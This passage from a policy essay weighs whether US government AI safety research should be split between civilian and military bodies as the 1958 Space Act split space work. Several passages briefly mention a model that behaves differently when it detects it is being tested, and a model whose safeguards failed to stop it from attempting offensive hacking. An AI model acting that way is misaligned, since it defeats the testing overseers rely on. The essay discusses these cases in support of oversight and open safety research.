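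Since 1966, the Freedom of Information Act has also let anyone request federal records. It is a slow substitute for a duty to publish, which makes the agency act first, because a requester has to know what to ask for and then pursue it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the White House's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

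The Space Act's military exception has no real counterpart in AI because there is no general rule of civilian control to make an exception to. An official who wants to classify a safety finding does not have to show that the work is mainly military. To copy the 1958 line, Congress would first have to declare that government research into how AI systems work and fail is civilian and public by default. It should probably leave out the Space Act's broad language about research "necessary" for defense. The same AI model can edit a letter or help plan an air strike, so the Defense Department could claim that nearly all research on it is necessary.

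The NSA's director can decide which models are unusually good at hacking, but not whether a civilian researcher may publish. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps write the secret test and decides which models meet its threshold. The memo proposes that nonprofit research centers with government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and advise the director. These centers would be a useful check on AI companies because they do not depend on them for money, but a weaker check on the military because the Defense Department sponsors them.

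The White House already settles some of the largest disputes, but it has no set procedure for doing so. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, according to Transformer. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before, with little effect on the outcome. NASA's Administrator could take a dispute with the Defense Department to the President, but CAISI's director, who works several levels down in the Commerce Department, has no such right.

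Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, did create one practical exchange of findings. It sets up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency work with companies to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. The clearinghouse does not cover flaws in how AI models behave. If an intelligence agency discovered that a widely used model acts differently when it detects a test, the order would not require the agency to tell CAISI. The two could discuss it through TRAINS, but the Air Force's silence about Agena B in 1959 shows how little a committee can do when a member withholds information. The 1963 agreement on space stations, which required each agency to list its studies by a deadline, would be a better example to follow.

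### Three projects under the 1958 test

If Congress applied the Space Act's military exception (U.S. Code, 2009) to government AI research, the Defense Department would get work "peculiar to or primarily associated with" the military, and a civilian body would get the rest.

One project develops a method for reading a model's internal workings. A model answers a question through billions of calculations, and the researchers look for patterns in them that show, for example, whether the model has detected that it is being tested. A hospital or a bank would want this method as much as an army would. Because the method is neither peculiar to the military nor mainly associated with it, the civilian body should direct the work and publish it. Other scientists could then try the method on any model that is free to download. Defense could also use it, and could keep secret what it finds in classified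 systems.

Another project measures how often a military targeting system mistakes a civilian truck for a rocket launcher. Only armed forces have such a system, so the work belongs to Defense. Publishing the detailed errors would show an enemy how to disguise its launchers. Defense could still publish how it measures errors and how many it will accept. It already does something similar with MIL-STD-882, its general standard for the safety of military equipment.

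A test of a model's hacking ability is much harder to classify as civilian or military. Hacking is a civilian problem because criminals attack hospitals and banks, but it is also a military one because foreign governments attack military networks and the NSA attacks theirs. The word "primarily" doesn't settle the question, just as it didn't for the hypothetical camera with a resolution of 30 meters. Choosing an agency also wouldn't determine what to publish, because some parts of the test are riskier to publish than others.

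Suppose the testers build 40 simulated company networks and ask a model to break into each. It gets into 30, and in three of those it uses flaws in real software that nobody had reported.

| What the test produces | What could go wrong | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The design and scoring method | Little, in most cases | Publish |
| The 40 networks | Companies could train models to pass the test | Publish a few after retiring them |
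| The score of 30 out of 40 | Attackers learn which model to use | Publish, if necessary after a delay |
| The three new flaws and how the model used them | Attackers could use them immediately | Tell the software makers, and publish after repairs |

The hacking test's method is mostly safe to publish, but some of its results are dangerous to publish for weeks or months. The 1955 satellite policy was the reverse, with public data and a secret rocket. If officials classified the whole test because of the three flaws, other researchers could not check whether the 40 networks were realistic or the scoring was fair, and would have to take the government's word on whether the model was dangerous.

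CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift shows that a government can publish methods in this field. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes another case, DualChem, a test the company Scale published to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. By contrast, Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House kept even its framework's testing measures secret.

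Some methods are dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might have to list the steps that amateurs usually get wrong, and that list would help an amateur. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested assessing the risk of certain kinds of AI research before deciding how openly to publish them, and sharing some only with groups that have good security. It also warned that people might cite security when their real motive was commercial. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for withholding each part of a test would make it harder for them to use security as a pretext.

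### How AI differs from rockets

Eisenhower moved the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to NASA by executive order, but no President can move a company's safety researchers to CAISI that way. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the President compel companies to accept contracts for national defense, might allow the government to take control of advanced AI development, though experts dispute this. Using the Act to staff a civilian body would be odd, because the legal justification would be military.

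Without owning the models, the government could still buy AI only from companies that let a civilian center test their models and publish an agreed summary. A company could refuse, but it would lose a large customer. Even with this rule, a duty to publish would cover only the government's research. Much of the best evidence would remain with the companies, which is probably the most serious difference from 1958.

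Findings about AI also spread more easily. Someone who read a published report on a rocket engine still had to build the engine, but someone who gets a copy of an AI model or a working method of attack can use it at once, and nobody can take it back. This is a good reason to delay publication and withhold some results. But it also makes open safety research more valuable, because a small company can adopt a published safeguard at almost no cost. Information could be dangerous in 1958 too. NASA and the Defense Department argued over measurements of the Earth that could help aim missiles.

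Safety work can also make AI more capable. Training models to follow instructions reliably, for example, made them much more useful as products. An open safety program might therefore help rival companies and foreign armies. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that the government build models far more powerful than private companies could afford, to study their dangers. The results of such a project could be unsafe to release even if its purpose were safety research.

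The word "primarily" helps somewhat. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users mainly helps people control models, while a cheaper way to train a model mainly helps people build them, even if a safety team found it. Many projects will do some of both, and nobody can reliably predict which effect will be larger. The civilian body would sometimes publish things it later regretted, but withholding everything that might make models more capable would leave very little open safety research.

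Some tests also need classified knowledge, such as whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon would work. A civilian AI center could use cleared staff, as the Space Act allowed NASA to do, and publish only the result. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that testers report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined. These reports would be classified under the proposal, but the government could release the result without revealing any test questions. Readers would have to trust the testers, but they would know that a test had taken place.

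### Would defense AI get weaker standards?

Defense may need safety research more than anyone, since its mistakes can kill people. If the best safety researchers worked only on the civilian side of a line, the military might field AI that they would have rejected. The defense think tank CNAS (2018) made this argument after Google withdrew from a Pentagon AI project that about 4,000 employees had opposed. It said such refusals created "a great moral hazard," because the military would adopt AI anyway and needed talented people to help it stay within ethical limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the Defense Department lacks standard, enforceable safety tests for AI.

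*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) explains how weak military standards could spread to civilian uses. Safety engineers set a limit on acceptable risk for a particular use, then demand evidence that the system stays within it. On one common four-level scale, a safety function may fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where it is needed at the lowest level, and in no more than 0.01 percent at the highest. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced such limits with general tests of what a model can do, which reveal little about whether it is safe for a specific job. Military and civilian standards influence each other, so police forces and power companies could come to accept the same lower standards.

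Their main example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although the models were known to be poor at Arabic. The results could then feed into other systems that recommended targets. Errors add up in such a chain. If it has four steps and each is independently right 95 percent of the time, all four are right only about 81 percent of the time. That failure rate, nearly one in five, is worse than the lowest level on the safety scale. AI models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the examples of poor accuracy may be out of date, but the argument for testing the whole chain in its actual use still holds.

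This evidence supports only part of the case against separation. Khlaaf and Myers West do not discuss a division like the one made in 1958, and the weak standards they describe arose without one. They blame the lack of independent scrutiny partly on corporate secrecy combined with military classification. They want legislatures, courts and the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. That would be easier if a civilian body published its methods and findings.

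But their argument does show that publishing general research would not be enough. Someone has to test the particular targeting system with its real data and operators, and much of that work would be secret. Civilian researchers with clearances would need to take part. A line like that of 1958 would allow this, since the 1958 line set which agency directed a project and did not stop the other from helping. Congress could also require the military to publish its risk limits for AI and explain any that were looser than the civilian ones, even if the test results stayed classified.

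The case for separation is that a civilian body would study problems that have no immediate military use and let outsiders check its work. A defense agency could do both, as ARPA often has, but only as long as its managers and budget allowed. If the government has to choose where to spend new money for general safety research, a civilian body with a duty to publish seems the better place. Cutting the military's own testing to pay for it would be a mistake.

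### Would foreign scientists trust it?

Defense ties have not stopped American allies from working with CAISI. Khanna's letter describes a joint evaluation with the British institute, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. The British institute also has close ties to intelligence. According to Transformer, its interim director in September 2025 was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

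Scientists in other countries have more reason to doubt CAISI's findings. NIST's list of the center's official tasks includes evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The center still publishes assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4, but not of new American ones. A researcher in Brazil or India could reasonably wonder whether a bad report on a Chinese model reflected the test results or the center's mission.

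If the model was free to download and the test was public, anyone could repeat the test, so a foreign researcher would not have to trust the center's motives. For an unreleased American model, foreigners would have only the center's word. They would have less reason to accept it if the center had ever lied for an intelligence agency, as NASA did about the U-2. A law creating an AI safety body should therefore let it withhold secrets but forbid it to publish false information about its work.

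Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concludes that an international body would suit research on AI risks better than a national one, and it might also seem more neutral. But the NSA would hardly share its secret tests with an organization that had Chinese members, and American companies might not share unreleased models. NASA's early agreements with other countries suggest starting more modestly, with a single project in which each country pays for its own part and all of them publish the results. Developing a method for reading a model's internal workings would be a good first project, because scientists could do it on public models without seeing anyone's secrets.
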